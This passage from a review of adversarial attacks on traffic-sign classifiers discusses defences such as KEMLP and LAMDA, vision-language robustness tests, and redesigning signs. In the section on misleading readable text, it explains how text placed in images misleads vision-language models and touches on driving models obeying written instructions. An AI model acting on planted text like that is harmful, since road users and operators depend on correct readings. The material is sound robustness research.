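| Clean shapes | Altered signs | 0.27 |

In Shah's table, the network trained on clean shapes scored lowest on altered signs, below the one trained on clean signs. Adding altered pictures to the training set raised the score for both shapes and signs. Shah concludes that learning from shapes played a crucial role in performance, but the table is stronger evidence for training on varied data than for training on shapes.

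Even this ranking is doubtful, because the scores contradict the text. The network trained on altered shapes had the best speed and the best generalizability, which should have given it at least 0.67, but it got 0.41. The slowest network got 0.92, although a zero for speed should have limited it to 0.67. The calculation seems to have given slower networks higher speed scores. The published figures also imply that the altered-shape network was at most 22% as accurate as the best network, so it would have done no better than guessing among four classes.

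So there is no clear gain to explain. A better experiment would compare a network trained on shapes and then signs with one trained on the same number of unrelated pictures and then signs, and one trained on signs alone. If only the first network still recognised signs with stickers on them, the improvement could be attributed to learning shapes. Even then, a network could not tell one speed limit from another by outline alone.

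### Combining separate checks with rules

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called KEMLP. It keeps the German-sign network from the 2017 sticker experiment unchanged and adds 18 models, each of which performs a narrower task.

An older image-processing program called GrabCut first separates the sign from its background. For a border check, the system deletes everything except the border, and a network with the same basic design as the main classifier tests, for example, whether the border is octagonal. For a content check, the system keeps only the middle of the sign and traces the edges in it, and another network checks for an arrow, a blank disc or the digits 20, 50 or 120. If GrabCut works properly, the system removes a sticker in the middle of a stop sign before the border network processes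 the image.

Two kinds of rule connect these checks to the final answer. A permissive rule lets a check confirm a sign, such as "if the border is octagonal, this is a stop sign." A preventative rule lets a check count against a sign, such as "if this is a stop sign, its border must be octagonal." Permissive rules need a feature unique to one sign. Six of the 12 signs in the experiment have a unique border, and the other six also need a content check. Both stop sign rules use the border, and no check tests for the word STOP, the feature that mattered most to people in Ma and colleagues' removal test.

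To decide whether a picture shows a stop sign, the system adds up the evidence:

total = b + w(2s − 1) + Σ u_i p_i − Σ v_j (1 − r_j)

Here s is 1 if the main classifier outputs "stop" and 0 otherwise. Similarly, p_i is 1 if permissive check i detects its feature, and r_j is 1 if preventative check j does. The weights w, u_i and v_j set each model's influence, and b accounts for how common stop signs are. A positive total means "stop". Permissive checks can only add to the total, and preventative checks can only subtract from it.

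Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0, the main classifier has a weight of 2 and each octagon check has a weight of 2.5:

| Picture | Main classifier | Permissive check | Preventative check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | +2 | +2.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stickered stop sign, misread by the main classifier | −2 | +2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Speed limit sign, misread as "stop" | +2 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

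The checks correct both errors only because their weights are large enough to override the main classifier. Training on clean signs would not produce such weights, because the main classifier is almost always right about clean signs and would get nearly all the influence. Gürel and colleagues therefore randomly flipped the main classifier's answers in some training examples, which made the system rely on the checks too.

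They tested the system on 40 pictures of stop signs, with the 2017 stickers added digitally. The table gives the percentage classified correctly, with and without the checks, for main classifiers with different training:

| Training of the main classifier | Alone, clean | Alone, stickers | With checks, clean | With checks, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 5 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Faint perturbations | 97.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 90 |
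| Small computed patches | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger computed patches | 57.5 | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |

Against these stickers, the checks raised the ordinary classifier's score from 2 signs to 35. Training on small patches worked as well without any checks, raising the score to 36, though the classifier then got two fewer clean signs right.

The checks had a clearer advantage on alterations that the training had not covered. When faint perturbations changed colours by up to 8 levels out of 255, the patch-trained classifier without checks got 28.8% right on a larger test set, while the ordinary classifier with checks got 71.8%. The checks also helped with reduced contrast, which was not designed to cause errors, raising the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4%. In fog they raised it by only two points. Gürel and colleagues report the best of several settings for each type of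 alteration, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high, though a single fixed setting also gave consistent improvements.

The stickers and most of the computed perturbations targeted only the main classifier. In one test, the researchers trained a copy of the whole system and computed faint perturbations on the copy. Against these perturbations, the checks raised accuracy from 60.5% to 76.2%, about half the gain they gave when the attack targeted the main classifier directly. But the attack through the copy was also weaker, so the test does not show how well the checks would work against an attacker who had studied them. The ring-shaped patches that Ji and colleagues placed around the rims of signs would be a good test, because the border checks depend on those pixels.

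The paper also has a mathematical guarantee. In a simplified case with n permissive and n preventative checks:

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

Here α is the probability that a check gives its signal when it should, and ε is the probability that it gives it when it should not. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, five checks of each kind guarantee at least 92% accuracy, and ten guarantee over 99%. These figures hold even if the main classifier misreads every attacked sign.

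But the guarantee assumes that the checks make their errors independently. In the real system, 14 of the 18 checks use the same border, which GrabCut extracts. If a leaf or a sharp shadow causes GrabCut to extract the wrong border, all 14 could give wrong results.

Much of KEMLP's gain therefore seems to come from redundancy. The extra models used parts of the sign that the attack had left intact. People applied their knowledge of signs to decide which parts of the sign each model used and how the models' outputs fitted together. Researchers could test whether that knowledge matters by replacing the checks with 18 networks that are given arbitrary pieces of the sign. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 German classes because rules and checks for all of them would have needed a lot of engineering.

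### From vision-language models to a small classifier

A vision-language model is a network trained on pictures together with text, so it can describe a picture or answer questions about it. It has already met shapes, colours and sign names in its training, and nobody has to write the rules by hand. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested six such models on German signs. Without special training they did badly, scoring between 1% and 31%. After further training on the German signs, they were much more accurate in shadow than two ordinary classifiers. The table gives the percentages correct for both classifiers and three of the six models:

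| Model | Clean | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls (ordinary classifier) | 94.9 | 55.8 |
| ViT-small (ordinary classifier) | 96.2 | 23.1 |
| MobileVLM | 88.2 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-13B | 97.2 | 86.5 |
| NVILA-8B | 99.0 | 86.0 |

The vision-language models were also far larger and had been trained on far more pictures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of size and data. These models are hard to run in a car, too. On a powerful data-centre chip, one of them took 851 milliseconds per answer and NVILA took 80 milliseconds. The usual target is under 100 milliseconds on much weaker hardware.

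MohajerAnsari and colleagues therefore tried to pass some of this robustness on to small classifiers in their 2026 paper, whose baseline results on stickers, shadows and patches of light appear above. In their training method, LAMDA, NVILA first describes signs from the training set in one sentence each, covering shape, colours, border, symbols and text. A second model, OpenCLIP, turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. LAMDA averages these vectors within each class c to get one description vector, d_c. OpenCLIP also turns each class name, such as "speed limit 50", into a vector, n_c. Both sets of vectors then stay fixed.

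The small classifier then trains on clean pictures with three loss terms:

loss = L_class + λ L_align + μ L_name

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. For L_align, a small extra network converts the classifier's internal features for a picture into a vector t of the same length as the description vectors. The loss is low when t is closer to the description of the correct class y than to the others:

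L_align = −ln [exp(t·d_y / τ) / Σ_c exp(t·d_c / τ)]

The product t·d_c measures how similar the two vectors are, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the classes. The features of a stop sign picture therefore have to match "red octagon with white letters" better than "white circle with a red border".

L_name tells the classifier which classes resemble one another. It sets a target for every class c, based on how similar that class's name is to the correct one:

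q_c = 1 / [1 + exp(−n_y·n_c / τ′)]

For a picture of a 50 speed limit sign, "speed limit 80" gets a higher target than "no entry". The classifier is trained to match its scores to these targets as well as to identify the correct class. After training, engineers discard the extra network and the text vectors, which leaves an ordinary classifier that runs at its original speed without the text model.

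The table gives the accuracy of four networks on German signs after this training, in per cent, with the gain over ordinary training in brackets:

| Network | Clean | Light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.99 (+4.0) | 79.4 (+3.6) | 73.9 (+12.5) | 54.8 (+4.4) |
| ResNet-34 | 99.99 (+3.9) | 76.1 (+2.3) | 65.9 (+9.3) | 60.4 (+5.1) |
| Swin-T | 99.99 (+0.5) | 76.6 (+1.0) | 74.4 (+3.3) | 69.1 (+2.2) |
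| ViT-B/16 | 99.99 (+1.0) | 75.4 (+4.3) | 76.3 (+8.2) | 60.8 (+1.9) |

On American signs, LAMDA also improved accuracy for every network and every type of alteration, by 1.5 to 13.2 points. None of the nine other defences helped in every case, though some beat LAMDA in particular cases. For example, compressing the pictures raised ResNet-18's accuracy on stickered German signs by 8.7 points, twice LAMDA's gain. MohajerAnsari and colleagues left out adversarial training because they compared only methods that train on clean pictures.

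The clean scores are surprisingly high. Four quite different networks all reached 99.99%, which would mean about one error in the 12,630 pictures of the full German test set. The best network on the public leaderboard makes about 37. The test may have been easier than the official one, so the other gains need to be repeated on the official test set. The number of trained networks also implies only one training run for each setting, so chance could account for gains of a point or two.

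LAMDA has a control that the other methods lack. The researchers replaced the sign text with irrelevant text and retrained ResNet-18. Its accuracy in shadow was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, whereas the real text had raised it by 12.5 points. The gain therefore depends on the content of the text, which includes the outlines, colours and symbols that people use, and not only on the added vectors and loss terms.

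But the irrelevant text may have been harmful, since it forced the network to match pictures to unrelated meanings. A closer control would use random vectors with the same pattern of similarity between classes as the real descriptions. If these worked as well, the useful information would be which signs are alike, not what they look like. The researchers also didn't remove the outline or the wording to test whether LAMDA had changed how much its networks rely on them.

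In the printed test on the Speed Limit 35 sign, LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. These readings come from four photographs of one sign with one pair of bars, each read by four networks. Even if all 16 readings were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. None of the digital attacks targeted LAMDA's own networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks adapted to the trained network for future work.

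### Vision-language models on covered signs

Larger models could also read signs directly as they become faster. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: A Dual-Judge Evaluation Protocol*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 30 British signs partly hidden by plain rectangles. They used four ways of prompting the model and asked for each answer three times. A language model marked the answers out of 10, and then judged separately whether each answer meant the same as a written reference. The counts in the paper give these percentages:

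| Part of the sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Of those, failing the match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 22 |
| 80% | 44 | 32 |
| 50% | 28 | 27 |
| 30% | 8 | 63 |
| 10% | 5 | 54 |

Few answers sounded good once most of the sign was hidden, and more than half of those did not match the reference. However, the matching test was strict, and about a fifth of the answers that sounded good failed it even when the whole sign was visible. People might also fail to read a sign that is 90% covered, but the researchers did not test people on the same pictures.

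The model's scores fell more slowly when the rectangle rose from the bottom of the sign than when it covered a random part. Noe and colleagues attribute this to the words and symbols near the top, which stayed visible longer. A person would probably benefit in the same way. The results were worst when three copies of the model divided the work, with one handling the image, one handling text and symbols, and one combining their reports. In KEMLP, by contrast, the extra models had different training and processed different parts of the sign, so their errors were less likely to coincide.

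The coverings were not computed to fool the model, but the patches in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* were. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) computed a separate patch for each of 11 models, which had to locate people rather than signs. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering. The patches fooled six detectors in 18% to 78% of these pictures and five small vision-language models in 9% to 58%. The rates varied more within each group than between the two groups.

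This result suggests that the vision-language models in the 2025 study of shadowed signs may have done well partly because the shadows were not designed to fool them. Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally, so printed ones might work less well. In their tests, some of the vision-language models also confidently marked the wrong place, which is harder to notice than a report that nobody was there.

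A model that makes little use of the image can still look robust in a test that only counts changed answers. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that driving decisions from current open models often stay the same when rain, fog or snow changes the scene. Tests on altered signs should therefore check that the answer is right and that it changes when the sign does.

### When readable text misleads the model

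A model that can read words can also be misled by them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes early experiments in which CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, identified an object as whatever a handwritten label on it said. The paper also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Newer models are also affected. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which tests 20 models on working out where a photograph was taken, gives examples in which inserted text naming another place shifted the answer towards that place.

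This weakness differs from the fragile features behind the 2017 stickers because people can read the misleading words too. In the invented example of the person and the machine, only the person failed when another word replaced STOP. The patches that Liang and colleagues computed for vision-language models contained shapes resembling text, while those for detectors contained fine repeating patterns. Learning to use words, as people do, seems to have changed both what the model can recognise and what an attacker can exploit.

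Some researchers have traced the problem to particular parts of the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies units in the later layers of CLIP that pass on the content of text in an image. Switching them off improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22% and lowered it on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports a similar remedy and names driving as an application at risk.

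Ignoring text suits a model that recognises animals or furniture better than one that reads road signs. Many American signs carry their message only in words, so a model that ignored text could not tell them apart. A sign classifier would have to read the sign's own text and disregard added text. People can often do this from the lettering, the layout and their knowledge of which words belong on signs.

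LAMDA's final classifier can choose only from a fixed list of signs, so it cannot obey written instructions, unlike the driving models in the heise online report. But its training descriptions mention the words and numbers on signs, so it may have learned to give them more weight. The published tests do not include signs with misleading words.

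## Redesigning signs for people and machines

All the defences described so far change only the classifier. Manufacturers make signs to published designs, so road authorities could change the designs instead. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) tried this by choosing new pictograms and colours for signs while training a classifier to read them. Their paper is an earlier version of *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks*.

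### Optimising the sign together with the classifier

Shua and colleagues extended adversarial training so that it searches over the set of sign designs, S, as well as the classifier, f:

minimise over S and f: average over images x of signs made to S of [maximum over δ of J(f(x + δ), y)]

Here J is the loss, δ is the attacker's change to the image and y is the correct class. The researchers could not print and photograph new signs at every step of this search, so they used synthetic images. They took 14 photographs of Austrian signs, half of them round prohibitions and half triangular warnings, and replaced the pictograms but kept the outlines and red borders. They then blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded the images. The experiment covered seven signs: no overtaking, no overtaking by lorries, no lorries, slippery road, road works, children, and cyclists crossing.

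For each sign, the researchers found five alternative pictograms on the internet, such as different silhouettes of a bicycle. They took one sign at a time, trained five networks on each candidate, and kept the pictogram with the highest average robust accuracy.

The search for colours was more gradual. Each pictogram started with a random colour c. The program trained the network briefly on attacked images, attacked the images of one sign again, and moved that sign's colour a small step in the direction that lowered the loss:

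c ← c − 0.01 × sign(∂J/∂c)

The researchers designed separate signs against two kinds of attacker. The digital attacker could change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels out of 255. The physical attacker could place four square stickers covering about 5% of the image, though the researchers added these to image files and never printed them. Both attackers had full access to the network, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of signs that adversarially trained networks classified correctly:

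| Attacker | Network | Standard, clean | Redesigned, clean | Standard, attacked | Redesigned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | ResNet-18 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 49.3 | 74.4 |
| Digital | MobileNet | 77.3 | 89.3 | 28.1 | 60.6 |
| Digital | VGG | 88.0 | 93.3 | 48.6 | 73.9 |
| Physical | ResNet-18 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 67.5 | 83.9 |
| Physical | MobileNet | 92.5 | 95.6 | 45.3 | 69.9 |

The gain of "up to 25.18%" reported in the abstract is in percentage points, as ResNet-18 rose from 49.25% to 74.43%. MobileNet had a larger gain of 32.5 points against the same attacker, though from a much lower start.

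Colour contributed more to the gain than the choice of pictogram. The standard pictograms on these signs are black, or black and red, so a network has to tell most of them apart by shape. The redesign adds colour as a second distinguishing feature, and an attacker may then have to overcome both. Random colours gave lower robust accuracy than the new pictograms in their usual colours, and so did seven very different colours assigned to the signs at random, so it evidently matters which sign gets which colour.

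The small number of signs probably helped. The search tended to choose colours at the extremes of the range a screen can show, and excluding white there are only seven: black, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. Seven signs can each have their own colour, but the German benchmark has 43 classes, so many signs would have to share one. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for real roads.

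### Testing the new signs on people

People must also be able to read the redesigned signs, so Shua and colleagues tested them in an online study. They assigned each participant to one of three groups, which saw the standard signs, signs designed to resist digital attacks, or signs designed to resist physical attacks. Each participant saw 14 images, two of each sign, and chose the meaning of each from seven options. The backgrounds and blurring were the same in all three groups.

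Among the 108 people in the analysis, average accuracy was 0.94 for the standard signs, 0.90 for the signs designed against digital attacks and 0.93 for those designed against physical attacks. The drop from the standard signs was statistically significant for the digital-attack designs (p < 0.01) but not for the physical-attack designs (p = 0.11). People made about two-thirds more errors on the digital-attack designs than on the standard signs, although the same redesign had raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images by almost six points.

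The study probably also makes the new signs look easier than they would be on a road. Before the test, participants saw a legend that showed each sign with its meaning, and the median session took about four minutes. The results show that people can recognise a new sign just after learning it, but not whether a driver who had never seen the sign would understand it. Such a driver might not, since people understood the redesigned "no motorcycles" sign mentioned earlier less than half as often as the old one.

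The researchers also excluded ten people because their accuracy was unusually low. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it could also remove people who couldn't read the signs. Colour-blind people may struggle with signs that rely more on colour, but Shua and colleagues leave them to future work. The participants also never saw the new signs with stickers on them, so the results don't show whether the redesign helps people read a damaged sign.

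### Coloured grids

In *RED*, Yang (2024) proposes the more drastic change of replacing a sign's plain background with a grid of coloured squares. The classifier classifies many small parts of the sign separately and takes a majority vote, so a sticker can affect only the votes from the parts it covers.

Voting works poorly on standard signs because a small part of a sign is rarely enough to identify it. With only 20% of the sign visible, accuracy was 65% on American signs and 71% on German ones. Adding a background grid of three by three coloured squares, different for each class, raised accuracy to 99% and 98%. Against a patch covering 30% of the sign, voting alone gave 63% accuracy on American signs and 87% on German ones, and adding the grid raised these figures to 95% and 99%.

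Yang also printed eight redesigned signs and took about 50 photographs of each in different places, weather and light. Accuracy on these physical signs was between 93% and 99% under different patch and sticker attacks. On the standard American signs used for comparison, however, the voting method oddly scored higher with stickers (88%) than without them (82%), so small differences in these results may not mean much.

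Unlike current designs, the grid repeats the sign's message across the whole surface, but only a machine that has learned the colours can use this repetition. The main experiments did not include people, and a stop sign with a patchwork background would lose the solid red that drivers are used to.

### Austrian and German pictograms

Authorities usually redesign signs to help people. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) tests how such a change affects a classifier. It compares three sets of pictograms for 24 signs: the current Austrian set, a proposed Austrian set that a designer based on studies of human readability, and the current German set. Four of the signs had no German version, so the researchers made substitutes.

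They used the synthetic method that Shua and colleagues later adopted. Corresponding images had the same background, blur and rain in all three sets, and only the pictogram differed. The table gives the percentage correct for a network design that had scored 99.66% on the German benchmark, averaged over three runs:

| Trained on | Tested on current Austrian | Tested on new Austrian | Tested on German |
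|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| New Austrian | – | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| German | 82.0 | 77.4 | 98.9 |

The networks recognised all three designs about equally well after training on them. They scored 15 to 23 points lower when switched to another design, even though the signs had the same meanings and mostly similar pictures.

A few signs caused most of the loss. The networks trained on German signs recognised the current Austrian ban on lorries with trailers only 1% of the time, and often misclassified it as the ban on all lorries. The German version shows the whole lorry, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Importance maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that the German-trained networks relied on the front of the lorry, which would explain the failure.

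The maps also suggested that networks ignore parts of a pictogram that a person needs to understand it. One Austrian sign warns of a driver going the wrong way on a motorway. The networks identified it almost entirely by the two cars at the bottom, ignoring the car at the top and most of the arrow. No other sign in the set had those two cars, so the networks could identify it without representing what was happening in the picture. Maletzky and colleagues write that machines only distinguish a pictogram from the others, while people try to understand it.

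On the current Austrian signs for pedestrian and cyclist crossings, the zebra stripes are so thin that they vanish when the image is degraded. Networks trained on these signs relied on the person in the pedestrian sign, while those trained on the German and new Austrian signs, which have bolder stripes, used the stripes. This difference may explain why the networks trained on current Austrian signs recognised only 29% of the new cyclist-crossing signs, though the researchers acknowledge that the maps alone cannot prove it.

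The researchers had hoped to derive general design rules for machine-readable signs, but the only one they found was to avoid thin lines and very small patches of ink. The designer of the new Austrian pictograms had already followed this rule, and the researchers expect it to help people too. They could not predict which other details a network would use. They concluded that signs should still be designed mainly for people to read, and that manufacturers should retrain their classifiers whenever signs change, if necessary on synthetic images made before the new signs go up.

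Maletzky and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Shua and colleagues' finding that sign design makes a large difference. But Maletzky and colleagues tested ordinary image degradation and did not give each sign its own colour, whereas Shua and colleagues tested attacks and let the colours vary freely. Design may matter most when someone is trying to fool the classifier.

### What road authorities have done

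Official bodies have so far been cautious. The 2023 American manual was the first US regulatory standard to include guidance on preparing roads for automated vehicles, according to Maryland's transport department (Maryland DOT, 2024). California's version of that guidance, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), advises authorities to make clear which lane a sign applies to, avoid clutter, and use standard design features on any sign the manual does not cover, but it does not ask for new pictograms. It also advises them to consider how fast the lights in electronic signs flicker, because this affects how consistently driving systems detect the signs.

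The guidance's one firm rule on machine-readable graphics is that they must be invisible to the human eye and must not make the sign harder for people to recognise. A visible coloured grid meant for machines would seem to break this rule, but a hidden code would not. Such a code could identify a sign whatever happened to its pictogram, but a driver could not see whether the code was damaged or wrong.

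A 2019 European law requires countries to consider both drivers and driver-assistance systems in their procedures for signs and road markings. According to the European Parliament's summary, a group of experts had to assess the case for common specifications by June 2021. In *Study on common specifications for road markings and road signs*, Babic, Babic and colleagues (2023) initially listed minimum sizes and reflective materials for signs among the options. After discussions with the experts, they limited their final assessment to road markings, because too little was known about how signs affect driver assistance.

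Babic and colleagues concluded that signs maintained well enough for people are generally good enough for cars up to Level 2. Higher levels of automation might require some redesign of roads. They also saw great potential in digital maps and in direct communication between roads and vehicles, which could give a car the information on a sign without a pictogram.

European regulators have left speed limit signs unchanged and told carmakers which signs to expect. The rules for testing speed-assistance systems list the speed limit signs used in each member state, the road safety observatory NRSO reports.

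### Replacing signs that people already know

The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* forbids its members to use symbols that conflict with its provisions, so a country that wanted colours chosen to suit a network would need an amendment if the design fell outside those rules. The United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members have 12 months to reject a proposal or ask for a conference. If fewer than a third do either, the amendment takes effect six months later for the members that did neither.

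This process was also used for a large set of amendments that the UN circulated on 12 May 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* lists them as scheduled to enter into force on 12 November 2026. According to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a discussion among volunteer map-makers, the amendments remove several alternative designs, including an older stop sign with a triangle inside a circle. The red octagon becomes the only permitted stop sign. One contributor assumes, without offering evidence, that the changes were made for sign-reading cars. Either way, having fewer variants should help classifiers, given how badly the Austrian and German networks performed on each other's signs.

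After changing the rules, authorities would have to replace the signs themselves. For years, drivers would encounter both old and new versions and have to learn both. Cars already on the road would have classifiers trained only on the old signs. If the Austrian results are a guide, those cars would misread some of the new signs until the manufacturer updated their software, so a change meant to make signs safer could make them less safe at first.

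Classifiers also change much faster than signs. The 2023 American manual was the first new edition in 14 years, though Hill (2023) reports in *FHWA aims to improve VRU safety with new traffic control manual* that the law now requires an update every four years. Shua and colleagues' search took less than 30 hours on one graphics card, but a sign tuned to a 2024 network could outlast several generations of cars.

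Some evidence suggests that the benefit would survive retraining. When Shua and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the signs designed against digital attacks, robust accuracy stayed within about three points of the original result. With a different method of adversarial training, the gain from the redesigned signs fell from 25.2 to 16.6 points. A harder test would be to design signs for one type of network and read them with another, but Shua and colleagues optimised the signs separately for ResNet-18, MobileNet and VGG and did not report such a test. They also produced different signs for the two kinds of attacker, while a real road needs one design that works for every make of car.
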